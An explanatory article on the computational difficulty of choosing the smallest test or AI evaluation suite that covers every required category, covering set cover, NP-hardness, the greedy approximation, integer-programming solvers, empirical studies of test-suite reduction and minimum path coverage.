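# How hard it is to find the smallest AI evaluation suite that covers every required category

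## What it means to cover a list of requirements with the fewest tests

Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and compare what it does with what it should do. Almost every program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers choose a finite set, called a test suite, and need a rule for deciding when it is good enough. A common kind of rule lists things the suite must exercise, such as every branch of the program. AI evaluation now works in much the same way. An evaluation suite is a set of prompts, tasks or whole benchmarks used to judge an AI system, and its designers often start from a list of hazards or capabilities. Running tests takes time and money, so in both fields people want the smallest suite that covers the list. How hard it is to find one depends on exactly how the problem is defined.

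Each requirement on the list is called a coverage item, and the rule that selects the items is a coverage criterion. *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing* (Hamburg and Born, 2021) defines coverage criteria as the criteria that determine "the test coverage items required to reach a test objective". A suite is called adequate if it exercises every item the criterion requires. The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) treats a criterion as a function that takes a program, its specification and a suite, and returns true or false. The function can also return the fraction of items covered, as in "85% branch coverage".

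*Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (Marcozzi, Bardin and colleagues, 2017) gives a software example, a toy program that classifies triangles. The program reads three side lengths and makes two decisions, whether all three sides are equal and whether at least two of them are. Each decision can be true or false, so branch coverage gives four coverage items. A triangle with sides 2, 2, 2 makes both decisions true, and one with sides 3, 4, 5 makes both false, so those two tests form an adequate suite. No single test could cover all four items, because the program reaches each decision only once per run.

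Path coverage requires testing every possible route through the program, which raises the smallest adequate suite to three tests. This program has only three possible routes, because the fourth would require all three sides to be equal and no two sides to be equal. A program with loops can have infinitely many paths, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and then no finite suite is adequate.

A test suite that covers every requirement can still miss bugs. In *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*, Ruland and Lochau (2022) planted three bugs in a short function that searches a list for the last occurrence of a value. Two tests, one with an empty list and one with a three-entry list, cover every branch but expose only two of the bugs.

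The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts its prompts for chat systems into twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and specialized advice, according to *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it. If each prompt belongs to exactly one category and the suite must include at least one prompt from each, the smallest adequate suite has twelve prompts, and any prompt from each category will do. That suite would be too small for grading chatbots, because MLCommons reserves its top grade for systems that give violating responses less than 0.1% of the time, and twelve prompts cannot measure a rate that low. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, nearly all of them included for reasons other than covering the twelve categories once.

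The items a suite must cover can be patterns in a model's internal activations rather than categories that a person wrote down. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that safety testing of language models lacks systematic criteria for adequacy, and they propose criteria that apply the software tester's notion of coverage to these patterns. They feed a small set of harmful prompts to a model, extract the main directions along which its activations vary, and measure how far a suite's prompts activate those directions, singly and in combination. Harmless prompts and near-duplicates of a harmful prompt should not raise the score.

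### Smallest in two senses

Pachl and Zaks (1993), in *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria*, define this mathematically. Let D be the set of all possible tests. Each coverage item corresponds to a subset X of D, the tests that exercise that item. A suite T is adequate if it contains at least one test from every non-empty X. We can also treat each test as the set of items it exercises. The task is then to pick the fewest sets that together contain every item, which is the set cover problem.

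Suppose there are six items, numbered 1 to 6, and five available tests:

| Test | Items it exercises |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

The suite {C, D, E} is adequate, but removing C would leave items 1 and 4 uncovered, removing D would leave items 2 and 5 uncovered, and removing E would leave items 3 and 6 uncovered. An adequate suite is irredundant if, as here, no test can be removed without leaving an item uncovered. The suite {A, B} is also adequate and has only two tests. No single test covers all six items, so two is the fewest possible and {A, B} is a minimum suite. Every minimum suite is irredundant, but an irredundant suite such as {C, D, E} can have more tests than the minimum.

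There is no limit to how many times larger an irredundant suite can be than the minimum. Suppose one test covers the first 100 of 200 items and a second test covers the other 100. Another 100 tests each cover one item from each half, with no item covered twice. Those 100 tests form an irredundant suite fifty times the size of the minimum, since the first two tests already cover every item.

Finding an irredundant suite is quick. A program starts with the whole pool and goes through it test by test, dropping a test whenever the remaining ones cover all of its items. One pass is enough because later removals can only reduce coverage, so a test that was necessary when checked stays necessary. For a pool of 60 tests and 12 items, this takes at most 720 look-ups if the program keeps a running count of how many remaining tests cover each item. The resulting suite depends on the order in which the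 tests are checked. In the example, checking A and B first leaves {C, D, E}, while checking C, D and E first leaves {A, B}. The tester can't tell from the procedure whether it has produced the larger or the smaller suite.

Checking every possible suite would identify the smallest one that covers every required category, but a pool of 60 tests has 2⁶⁰ subsets, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need more than 36 years. Complexity theory addresses whether a much faster method exists.

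### What NP-hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough standard for whether a method scales. The pass that drops redundant tests runs in polynomial time, but the search through all subsets does not, because each additional test doubles the number of subsets to check.

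NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is "Does this pool contain an adequate suite of at most ten tests?" If the answer is yes, the evidence is the suite itself, which is quick to check but may be harder to find. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without being given such evidence. Whether P and NP are the same is a famous open problem.

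A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast method for Y then yields a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it.

Pachl and Zaks did so for minimum test suites. (Their paper dates from May 1993, follows a 1991 IBM report and went online only in December 1999, so it can be mistaken for a later result.) They started from graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network with the fewest colours so that no two linked points match. A test fixes a value for each of a program's parameters, and a coverage item requires particular values for some of them, such as "q₁ = true and q₃ = false". Two items conflict if they require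 different values of the same parameter. One test can cover a group of items exactly when no two of them conflict. If each item is a point and conflicting items are linked, finding the fewest tests that cover every item is the same as colouring the points with the fewest colours, with one test for each colour.

That argument turns test selection into colouring, but the hardness proof has to go the other way and turn an arbitrary network into a set of coverage items. Pachl and Zaks create one true-or-false parameter for each point, and the item for that point requires its own parameter to be true and its neighbours' parameters to be false. Two items then conflict exactly when their points are linked. A fast method for finding minimum suites would therefore also be a fast way to colour any network with the fewest colours. Even deciding whether three tests are enough is NP-hard.

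To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one reduces a known NP-hard problem to it, and it is easy to get this direction wrong. Ruland and Lochau write that finding a "minimal" set of tests is NP-hard because it is "reducible to the minimum set-cover problem". Finding the smallest suite is NP-hard, but that reduction doesn't prove it. Many easy problems also reduce to set cover, and such a reduction shows only that a solver for set cover could be used to solve them.

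Their word "minimal" is also ambiguous. They use it for a suite with the fewest tests, but Pachl and Zaks use it for an irredundant suite, one from which no test can be removed without losing coverage. Pachl and Zaks find such a suite in time proportional to the square of the input's length, provided the input is in a suitable form. George Mason University's *Help Page for the Minimal MUMCUT Coverage Web Application*, which accompanies a tool for testing logical conditions, warns that the tool's suites are minimal but "not necessarily minimum", and suggests passing the problem to an optimisation solver if the user wants a minimum suite. So finding a "minimal" suite is NP-hard if the word means having the fewest tests, but can take a single pass through the pool if it means irredundant.

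NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics on 3 December 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The proof that Anthropic released in November, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), settles only an algebraic analogue of the question.

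"NP-hard" also doesn't mean "takes exponential time". Many researchers used to assume something close to that for 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain shape. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the assumption with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential, though still faster than any polynomial (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer's memory can hold.

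All such results describe how the worst inputs behave as inputs grow without limit, and Szeider's figure is an extreme case. No single input is NP-hard. The five-test table above has 31 non-empty subsets of tests, which a person could check by hand. A safety team with one pool of prompts and one list of categories also has a single instance, which may well be easy. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work fine on the problems people care about. For set cover in particular, researchers know several easy special cases and how close a fast method can come to the minimum.

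### Selecting tests, generating them, and whether any will do

So far, "find" has referred to three different tasks. Selection means choosing a small, adequate subset of an existing pool of tests, using a table of which test exercises which item. Generation means producing the test inputs when no pool exists. Existence means determining whether any adequate suite is possible.

A method for generating tests can cover every required category without minimising the number of tests. *Who Tests the Testers* (2026) describes SIRAJ, a method that starts from seven fixed categories of risk for AI agents (systems that act through software tools). It prompts a language model for eight concrete harmful outcomes in each category, then for test cases based on those outcomes. The version used for comparison in that paper aimed for 500 test cases per environment, although seven would be enough if the only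 requirement were one test per category.

The difficulty of deciding whether a covering suite exists varies the most. With a listed pool, it is enough to check whether the whole pool covers every item, because if it doesn't, no part of it does. When tests are combinations of parameter values, Pachl and Zaks show that deciding whether any permitted test exercises an item can be as hard as 3-SAT. In their general setting, then, even an irredundant suite can't be found in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their method is fast because it requires the input in a form that makes a suitable test easy to find, and rewriting a problem into that form can itself take exponential time.

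The problem is worse for arbitrary programs because some code is dead, which means that no input ever causes it to run. If a program contains dead code, no suite can cover all its statements. Zhu and colleagues report that whether a given piece of code is dead is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Testers can aim to cover only the code that can run, but then they may be unable to tell whether they have finished. Marcozzi and colleagues observe that testers who fail to cover an item often cannot know whether their suite is weak or the item is impossible to cover. Their tool removes up to 27% of the items in a program as impossible or redundant, but it is not guaranteed to find them all.

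If a generator produces a suite that runs every statement, that suite proves that none of the statements is dead. If it fails to cover a statement, that usually leaves open whether any test could, unless the search was limited in some way. The algorithms in *Towards Bounded Infeasible Code Detection* (2012), for example, cap the number of times each loop may repeat and guarantee that any statement their tests leave unexecuted is infeasible within that cap. Infeasible here means that no run passes through the statement and then finishes properly, though a run might still reach it and fail later.

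In AI evaluation, whether any test can meet a requirement may depend on how the designer words it. Anyone can write "a prompt that asks for defamatory content." But "a prompt that gets this model to produce defamatory content" may not exist, and a team that has tried a thousand prompts without success cannot tell whether the model is safe or the prompts were poor.

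## Shrinking an existing software test suite

Test suites tend to grow because testers add tests whenever programmers change the code and rarely remove old ones, since it is hard to tell which ones are unnecessary. *A Methodology for Controlling the Size of a Test Suite* (Harrold, Gupta and Soffa, 1993) describes how to formulate the problem of shrinking such a suite. Each coverage item gets a list of the tests that exercise it. The task is then to find the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest collection of tests that includes at least one from every list. The formulation needs only the lists, so it works for any coverage criterion, whether the items are branches of the code or clauses of a specification.

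Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and Harrold and colleagues knew of no approximation method, so they devised a heuristic, a quick procedure that usually gives a small suite but does not guarantee the smallest. The heuristic first selects every test that is the only one to exercise some item, because any adequate suite must contain those tests. It then turns to the uncovered items that have two tests each, and repeatedly picks the test that exercises the most of them until all are covered. It does the same for items with three tests, then four, and so on. When tests tie, it picks the one that exercises the most uncovered items with one more test each, moving to items with still more tests if the tie remains. If no group of items breaks the tie, it picks at random.

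Their worked example has eight items and seven tests. Only test 5 covers item 2, so the heuristic picks it first, and it also covers item 1. Three of the remaining items are covered by two tests each. Tests 1 and 6 each cover two of those three items, so the heuristic breaks the tie by looking at the items covered by three tests. Test 1 covers at least one of these and test 6 covers none, so it picks test 1. One item covered by two tests still remains. Those two tests tie, and the same tie-break selects test 3, which covers everything left. The final suite is tests 1, 3 and 5.

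Harrold and colleagues had five graduate students write tests for small C routines, such as a triangle classifier and a sorting procedure. The heuristic then removed between 19% and 60% of the tests without losing coverage. These suites were easy cases for an algorithm because the largest had only 16 tests, and a computer can check all 65,536 of its subsets almost instantly.

### Why choosing from a pool is hard

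Harrold and colleagues list the tests that cover each item. Listing the items that each test covers instead gives the set cover problem of the previous section. A hardness proof must do the reverse and turn any set cover problem into a pool of tests, with one item for each element and one test for each set. This works if tests can cover arbitrary groups of items, which real programs allow. For example, a program can read a single number and contain one block of code per item, where each block runs only if the number is on that block's list. Each test is a number, and the lists can be chosen so that each test runs exactly the blocks for the items in its set. A fast method for finding the smallest adequate suite in every pool would therefore solve every set cover problem quickly.

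Like Ruland and Lochau, Hsu and Orso mistakenly argue in *MINTS* that the task is hard because it reduces to set cover. Lin, Jabbarvand and colleagues (2018) give the reduction in the right direction in *Nemo*, from set cover to the task.

Set cover is itself hard because it contains an older problem, vertex cover. Given a network of points and links, vertex cover asks for the fewest points such that every link has at least one chosen end. Treat each link as an item, and each point as a test that exercises all the links ending there. The smallest adequate suite is then the smallest vertex cover, which has long been known to be NP-hard to find. Every link has two ends, so the task remains hard even if exactly two tests in the pool exercise each item. (Choosing benchmarks has a hardness proof of its own, which a later section gives.)

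### How close a fast method can get

The obvious fast method is the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the test that covers the most uncovered items. Hsu and Orso trace it to a 1979 paper by Chvátal, so an approximation method already existed when Harrold and colleagues were writing. If no test covers more than d items, the greedy suite has at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as many tests as the minimum. This sum is about 1.8 for d = 3, 2.7 for d = 8 and 5.2 for d = 100, and it never exceeds 1 + ln d, where ln is the natural logarithm.

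The proof gives each test that the greedy algorithm picks a weight of 1, split equally among the items that the test newly covers. If a test covers five new items, for example, each gets a weight of 1/5. The total weight of all the items therefore equals the number of tests picked. If a test S from a minimum suite covers d items, then just before the greedy algorithm covers the first of them, S would cover d new items. The algorithm always picks a test that covers the most new items, so its pick covers at least d, and the first item gets a weight of at most 1/d. By the same reasoning, the next gets at most 1/(d − 1), and so on down to the last, which gets at most 1. The items of S therefore have a total weight of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. Every item belongs to some test in the minimum suite, so the number of tests picked is at most the number in the minimum suite multiplied by this sum,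 with d set to the number of items covered by the suite's largest test.

The greedy algorithm can fail to find the smallest suite even in a small pool. Suppose 14 items are arranged in two rows of seven. One test covers the top row and another covers the bottom row, so two tests are enough. Three more tests cover both rows of columns 1 to 4, columns 5 and 6, and column 7, respectively. The table shows how many new items each test would cover at each step.

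| Test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Columns 1–4 | **8** | 0 | 0 |
| Columns 5–6 | 4 | **4** | 0 |
| Column 7 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The greedy algorithm picks the block of eight, then the block of four, then the block of two, for three tests in total. Dropping redundant tests afterwards does not help, because the blocks don't overlap and so each one is necessary. The heuristic of Harrold and colleagues picks the same three tests, because it behaves just like the greedy algorithm when exactly two tests cover each item, as they do here. The gap grows as the rows get wider. With 1,023 columns and blocks that halve in the same way, the greedy algorithm picks ten tests, while two are still enough.

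The tester can also use the costs from the proof to work out how much larger than necessary a particular greedy suite could be. In the 14-item example, the items in the first block cost 1/8 each, those in the second 1/4 and those in the third 1/2. A whole row costs 4/8 + 2/4 + 1/2 = 1.5, and no test's items cost more than that. The total cost is 3, so any adequate suite needs at least 3/1.5 = 2 tests. A tester with only the greedy result would therefore know that the minimum is two or three tests.

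The 1993 heuristic can do worse than the greedy algorithm, although Hsu and Orso write that it always does at least as well. Suppose test A covers items 1, 3 and 4, test B covers items 2, 5 and 6, and test C covers items 1 and 2. Two more tests each cover items 3 and 4, and another two each cover items 5 and 6. The greedy algorithm picks A and B, which together cover all six items. The heuristic starts with items 1 and 2, because only two tests cover each of them, and picks C because it covers both. It then needs two more tests, for a total of three.

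Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better results than the greedy algorithm. Specifically, for any fixed ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m of the minimum on m items. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) traces how researchers reached this limit. Lund and Yannakakis ruled out guarantees below about a quarter of log₂ m in 1994, and Feige then raised that bound to essentially ln m. Both results assumed that some problems in NP take noticeably longer than polynomial time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, needed only P ≠ NP.

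These proofs turn a logical formula into a set cover problem. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, a small suite covers everything; otherwise, every adequate suite is larger by a factor of almost ln m. An algorithm with a better guarantee could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

The logarithm comes from a gadget that Feige used and Dinur and Steurer reuse, which consists of a block of m items and many different ways of splitting it into k parts. The k parts of a single split cover the block exactly, but parts from different splits overlap much as random parts would, so each new one covers only about 1/k of what is left. After s such parts, roughly a fraction (1 − 1/k)ˢ of the block remains, so covering all of it takes about k ln m parts. If there is a satisfying assignment, it determines a choice of parts that come from the same split in every block.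 If there is none, any suite has to mix splits in many of the blocks, and each of those blocks then needs about ln m times as many parts.

Like NP-hardness, this limit concerns only the worst inputs, and the greedy algorithm may do much better on an ordinary test pool.

### When the minimum is easy to find

If each test covers only one item, picking any one test per item gives the smallest possible suite. The automotive test suites in *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025) are close to this case, since covering every requirement takes at least as many tests as there are requirements. The difficulty there comes from a second goal, which is to choose tests that are as different from one another as possible within a fixed budget.

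When each test exercises at most two items, the problem is still easy, though the method is less obvious. If each item is a point and each two-item test is a link between two points, a matching is a set of links that share no points. Fast algorithms for finding a largest matching have existed since the 1960s. A smallest suite consists of the tests in a largest matching, plus one test for each item still uncovered. With 12 items and a largest matching of five links, five tests cover ten items and two more cover the rest, for a total of seven.

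Any suite that covers all 12 items needs at least seven tests. If the tests are added one at a time, those that cover two new items when added share no items with each other. They therefore form a matching, so there can be at most five of them. Every other test adds at most one new item, so the suite needs at least 12 − 5 = 7 tests. The greedy algorithm can miss the minimum even when each test covers at most two items. With four items and tests covering {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, it may pick {2, 3} first and then need both of the other tests, which would have been enough on their own. The resulting suite is 1.5 times the minimum size, the worst that the guarantee allows when d = 2.

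The problem becomes NP-hard when each test can cover three items. Suppose there are 30 items and every test covers exactly three. Ten tests can cover all the items only if no two of those tests share an item. Deciding whether a suite contains such a set of tests is a classic NP-hard problem.

The time needed to find the smallest suite depends more on the number of items than on the number of tests. A program can keep a table with one entry for every subset of the items, recording the fewest tests found so far that cover that subset. It begins with the empty subset, which needs no tests. For each test in the pool, it then checks whether adding that test to any subset already reached covers a larger subset with fewer tests than the table records. After the last test, the entry for the full set of items is the size of the smallest suite. With n tests and m items, this takes about n·2ᵐ steps.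 For the pool of 60 tests and 12 items in the previous section, that is about 250,000 steps, compared with 2⁶⁰ subsets of tests. With 24,000 tests and 12 items, it is about 100 million steps, which takes a laptop a few seconds at most.

Theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable because, for a fixed number of items, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the input. Each extra item doubles the size of the table, so the method is impractical for long lists. With 40 items, the table would have more than a trillion entries.

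The problem is also easy when the items form a line and each test covers a consecutive stretch of it, as when each test file works with an unbroken run of versions of a program. One method always finds a minimum suite, however many items and tests there are. It takes the leftmost uncovered item, adds whichever test covers that item and reaches furthest to the right, and repeats until every item is covered. This works because any adequate suite must contain a test that covers the leftmost uncovered item, and swapping that test for the one that reaches furthest right loses no coverage that is still needed.

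### Solving real suites exactly

Most real test pools fit none of these easy cases, so researchers often use general-purpose solvers, usually by writing the problem as an integer program. Each test gets a variable that is 1 if the suite includes the test and 0 if not. The solver minimises the sum of these variables while requiring that, for each item, the variables of the tests that exercise it add up to at least 1. In the five-test table of the previous section, tests A and C exercise item 1, so its constraint is x_A + x_C ≥ 1.

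The solver first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers, which makes the problem easy to solve. The relaxed answer is a lower bound on the true minimum. Suppose there are three items and three tests, each covering a different pair. Each item is covered by two tests, so half of each test satisfies every constraint, for a total of 1.5. A real suite therefore needs at least two tests, and two are enough. If the bound doesn't prove that a suite is minimal, the solver picks a test and considers separately the suites that include it and those that don't. It discards either case if its lower bound is at least the size of the best suite found so far. This can still take exponential time, but when the solver finishes, it has proved that its suite is a minimum.

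Recent work on quite different kinds of testing uses the same covering program. *SeqTG* (2026) uses it as the last step in shrinking suites that must cover combinations of settings, and *ReFuzz* (2025) uses it to shrink sets of tests for computer processors. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) runs two unrelated solvers on each problem and logs any case where their answers differ in size. In its pilot, the answers usually differed because one solver had run out of time before proving its answer optimal. The check is sensible because a suite from an interrupted solver may not be a minimum.

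Hsu and Orso tested the approach on eight C programs. Seven came from the Siemens suite, a standard collection of small programs, and had 173 to 570 lines of code and 1,052 to 5,542 tests each. The eighth, flex, has about 12,400 lines and 548 tests. They combined five versions of each program with eight ways of weighing suite size, running time and past success at finding bugs, to make 320 problems. Every reduced suite had to keep the original's statement coverage. Their tool sent each problem to six solvers, and the fastest always found an optimal suite in less than seven seconds on computers from the 2000s.

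The commercial solver CPLEX finished all 320 problems, while MiniSat+, which translates the constraints into a logical formula, exceeded a four-hour limit on 79 of them. Hsu and Orso suspect that solvers built around the relaxed problem suit this task better than those that rely on logical search alone. They also point to a 2007 solver competition in which some entrants took only a few minutes to solve problems with more than 75,000 variables (tests, in test selection) and 170,000 constraints (items to cover).

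Arito, Chicano and Alba, in *On the application of SAT solvers to the Test Suite Minimization Problem*, used MiniSat+ on the seven Siemens programs. A SAT solver answers only yes-or-no questions, so they asked whether one test was enough to cover everything, then two, then three, until the answer was yes. The last "no" proves that no smaller suite exists. They also computed the highest coverage possible with each smaller number of tests, and the times below include that work.

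A second round of runs excluded every test whose items were all covered by a single other test. Removing such a test can't change the size of the smallest suite, because the other test can always replace it.

| Program | Tests | Tests after removal | Items | Minimum suite | Time, all tests | Time after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tcas | 1,608 | 5 | 54 | 4 | 73 s | 0.3 s |
| schedule2 | 2,710 | 13 | 119 | 4 | 196 s | 0.3 s |
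| schedule | 2,650 | 4 | 126 | 3 | 492 s | 0.2 s |
| printtokens2 | 4,115 | 28 | 192 | 4 | 56 min | 1.4 s |
| printtokens | 4,130 | 40 | 195 | 5 | 57 min | 2.2 s |
| totinfo | 1,052 | 21 | 117 | 5 | 2.1 days | 1.0 s |
| replace | 5,542 | 215 | 208 | 8 | 17 days | 346 s |

Most of the difficulty in these pools came from redundant tests. The program replace has 5,542 tests, but only 215 matter for coverage, and a simple pairwise comparison finds them. For schedule, only four tests remain, so the problem can be solved by hand. The heuristics that Arito and colleagues tried did worse on the harder programs. For replace, a local search selected about ten tests on average, although eight are enough. A genetic algorithm did not reliably reach full coverage on any of the seven programs.

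In their results for replace, the best single test covers 90% of the items, the best three cover 96%, and covering the last 4% takes five more. A tester could instead fix the number of tests and cover as many items as possible. For that version of the problem, the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, as a later section explains.

Adding goals can make finding an exact solution slow again. Lin and colleagues studied five GNU programs with 158 to 746 tests each. Their solver took about a second per program to find the smallest suite that kept all statement coverage and, among suites of that size, caught the most known bugs. When they instead limited the suite to 10% of the tests and sought the best combination of coverage and bugs found, the solver took between 26 minutes and 12 hours.

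Lin and colleagues also showed that finding the optimal answer to a badly chosen formula can produce a bad suite. Hsu and Orso's formula scores each test by the number of bugs it finds and adds up the scores, so two tests that find the same three bugs count as finding six. In Lin and colleagues' example, this formula keeps two such tests and drops the only test that finds a fourth bug. Their own formula counts each bug once, but this requires many more variables, which explains the longer running times.

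### Whether smaller suites miss more bugs

A reduced suite keeps its coverage by construction, but the dropped tests may find bugs that the remaining ones miss. Heimdahl and George's *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests* summarises three earlier experiments with conflicting results. Wong and colleagues planted bugs in common UNIX utilities, generated random suites that met a coverage criterion, and found that reducing those suites caused little or no loss in bugs found. Rothermel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on seven C programs and found large losses, as did Jones and Harrold. In the last two studies, the loss ranged from none of the bugs to all of them, depending on the suite.

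Heimdahl and George ran an experiment on a model of an aircraft's flight guidance system, supplied by the manufacturer Rockwell Collins. They searched the model's revision history for the kinds of mistakes its developers had made, then created 100 faulty versions, each with one such mistake. For each of six coverage criteria, a tool generated a separate test for every item to be covered, which gave suites of 115 to 537 tests. To reduce a suite, they went through its tests in random order and kept each one that added coverage. They did this five times per suite in case one ordering was lucky.

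The reduced suites were 82% to 94% smaller and found 7% to 16% fewer bugs. Under the strictest criterion, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, the average suite shrank from 334 tests to about 32, and the number of bugs it found fell from 72 to about 67. Under the weakest, which requires only that every variable take each of its possible values, the number of bugs found fell from 32 to 27. The five reductions of each suite gave similar results, whereas results in the earlier studies varied widely.

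Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how the tests are used. Heimdahl and George consider any loss unacceptable for software that flies aircraft. For a quick check before a programmer submits a change, running a tenth of the tests and finding more than 90% of the bugs could be attractive. Their results also give reason to doubt the coverage criteria themselves. The baseline of 100 randomly generated tests found 66 bugs, while the 313 tests built to cover every transition in the model found 64.

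The earlier studies could disagree without any of them being wrong, because the loss in bug detection depends heavily on how hard the planted bugs are to trigger once a test reaches them. Suppose a bug sits in one statement, 50 tests run that statement, and the reduced suite keeps one of them at random. If 90% of those tests expose the bug, the reduced suite misses it one time in ten. If only 10% expose it, the reduced suite misses it nine times in ten, while the full suite would almost certainly catch it. Heimdahl and George suggest other causes for the disagreement, including the strictness of the coverage criterion and the incomplete coverage of Jones and Harrold's original suites.

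Lin and colleagues' results show that suites of the same minimum size can find different numbers of bugs. For the search tool grep, keeping all statement coverage takes at least 59 of the 746 tests. The full suite finds 54 planted bugs. A 59-test suite chosen with the earlier formula finds 29 of them, and the best possible 59-test suite finds 36. For the compression program gzip, a suite of 45 of the 397 tests, chosen with either formula, finds 50 of 56 bugs.

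When full coverage wasn't required, the solver could find all 54 bugs in grep with only 37 tests, leaving 60 of the 1,695 statements uncovered. With 75 tests, it could find every bug and cover every statement. So the smallest suite with full coverage was a poor choice for finding bugs, and a suite with 16 more tests could have avoided missing any. However, the solver had the list of bugs in advance. A tester looking for unknown bugs can't choose tests this way, and can only hope that tests that found past bugs will find new ones.

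Reduction can also do harm later, when the program changes. Ruland and Lochau illustrate this with their list-searching function and its three bugs. After the programmer fixes the first bug, two of their four tests cover every branch, so a minimiser drops the other two. One of the dropped tests searches a three-entry list for a value that isn't there. Once the programmer fixes the second bug, that test would expose the third, which the two remaining tests miss.

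They then measured the effect on 13 functions from three open-source C projects, each with 4 to 18 recorded changes. They planted a bug in each version and compared 144 combinations of methods for choosing, generating and reducing tests. The best combinations caught about 37% of the bugs, and most of these did not reduce the suite at all. Two that did equally well used a reduction method that favours dissimilar tests and tends to leave larger suites. Exact minimisation noticeably weakened bug detection when testers carried the reduced suite forward from one version to the next, because each round cut down an already reduced suite.

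All these experiments used planted bugs, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and most used small programs. In every study except Wong and colleagues', suites reduced for coverage alone usually found fewer bugs, though the size of the drop varied. Heimdahl and George suggest keeping every test, running those most likely to find bugs first, and stopping when time runs out.

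## Covering every branch of a program with the fewest runs

When a tester starts from a program's code, every route through the code is a possible test, and even a short program can have too many routes to list. Covering every branch with the fewest routes is still easier than choosing the fewest tests from a given pool, because a fast algorithm always finds the smallest set of routes.

A control-flow graph maps the routes through a program. Each point represents a block of code that runs without interruption, and each arrow, or edge, represents a possible step from one block to another. One point marks the program's start and another its finish. A run follows a path from start to finish and may repeat loops along the way. Edge coverage, the graph's version of branch coverage, requires every edge to be on the path of at least one run.

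A program with two if–else statements, one after the other, has four paths: true-true, true-false, false-true and false-false. Two of them, such as true-true and false-false, cover every branch. One path is not enough, because a run cannot take both branches of the same statement. With 20 such statements there are more than a million paths, but two are still enough, since one run can take every true branch and another every false branch.

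### Finding the minimum with a flow

The fast algorithm counts how many runs use each edge instead of listing paths. Every edge must have a count of at least 1, and at every point between start and finish, as many runs must leave as arrive. Counts that satisfy the second condition are called a flow, and the number of runs leaving the start is the flow's total. The task is to find a flow that uses every edge and has the smallest possible total.

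The counts are easy to turn back into runs. In a graph without loops, the algorithm begins at the start, follows any edge whose count is above zero, subtracts 1 from that count, and continues until it reaches the finish. It never gets stuck, because as many runs leave each point as arrive. It traces more runs the same way until every count is zero.

*Minimum Number of Test Paths for Prime Path and other Structural Coverage* (Dwarakanath and Jankiti, 2018) describes a simple way to find the smallest flow. The algorithm first covers everything by adding a run through each item that still lacks one. It then looks for a path from start to finish on which every edge has a run to spare, and subtracts one run from each of those edges. The search may also cross an edge backwards, which adds a run to that edge instead of removing one. When no such path is left, the total number of runs is as small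 as possible.

Suppose a program has three successive if–else statements and a tester has chosen these runs:

| Run | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | true | true | false |

This suite is irredundant, because each run is the only one to take one of the false branches. But each true branch has a count of 2, so every edge on the path true-true-true can lose one run and still be covered. The algorithm subtracts that path, even though none of the three runs follows it. Every branch now has a count of 1, and the algorithm can convert the counts back into two runs, such as true-true-true and false-false-false.

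A simple way to prove that a suite is as small as possible is to find an equally large group of edges, no two of which can lie on the same path. Each edge in the group needs its own run. For example, if the true branch of one if–else statement contains another if–else statement, a run can take only one of the inner true branch, the inner false branch and the outer false branch, so three runs are necessary. Dilworth's theorem, which Ntafos and Gonzalez (1984) discuss in *On the Computational Complexity of Path Cover Problems*, guarantees that a graph without loops has such a group as large as the smallest suite. Set cover has no such guarantee. In the previous section's example, each of the three tests covered a different pair of the three items. Any two items shared a test, so this argument would show only that one test is necessary, although the minimum is two.

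Loops reduce the number of runs needed, because a run can take one branch on one pass and the other on the next. If both if–else statements sit inside a loop, one run can cover all four branches. The algorithm handles loops by merging all the points that can reach one another into a single point, because a run that enters such a group can use every edge inside it before leaving.

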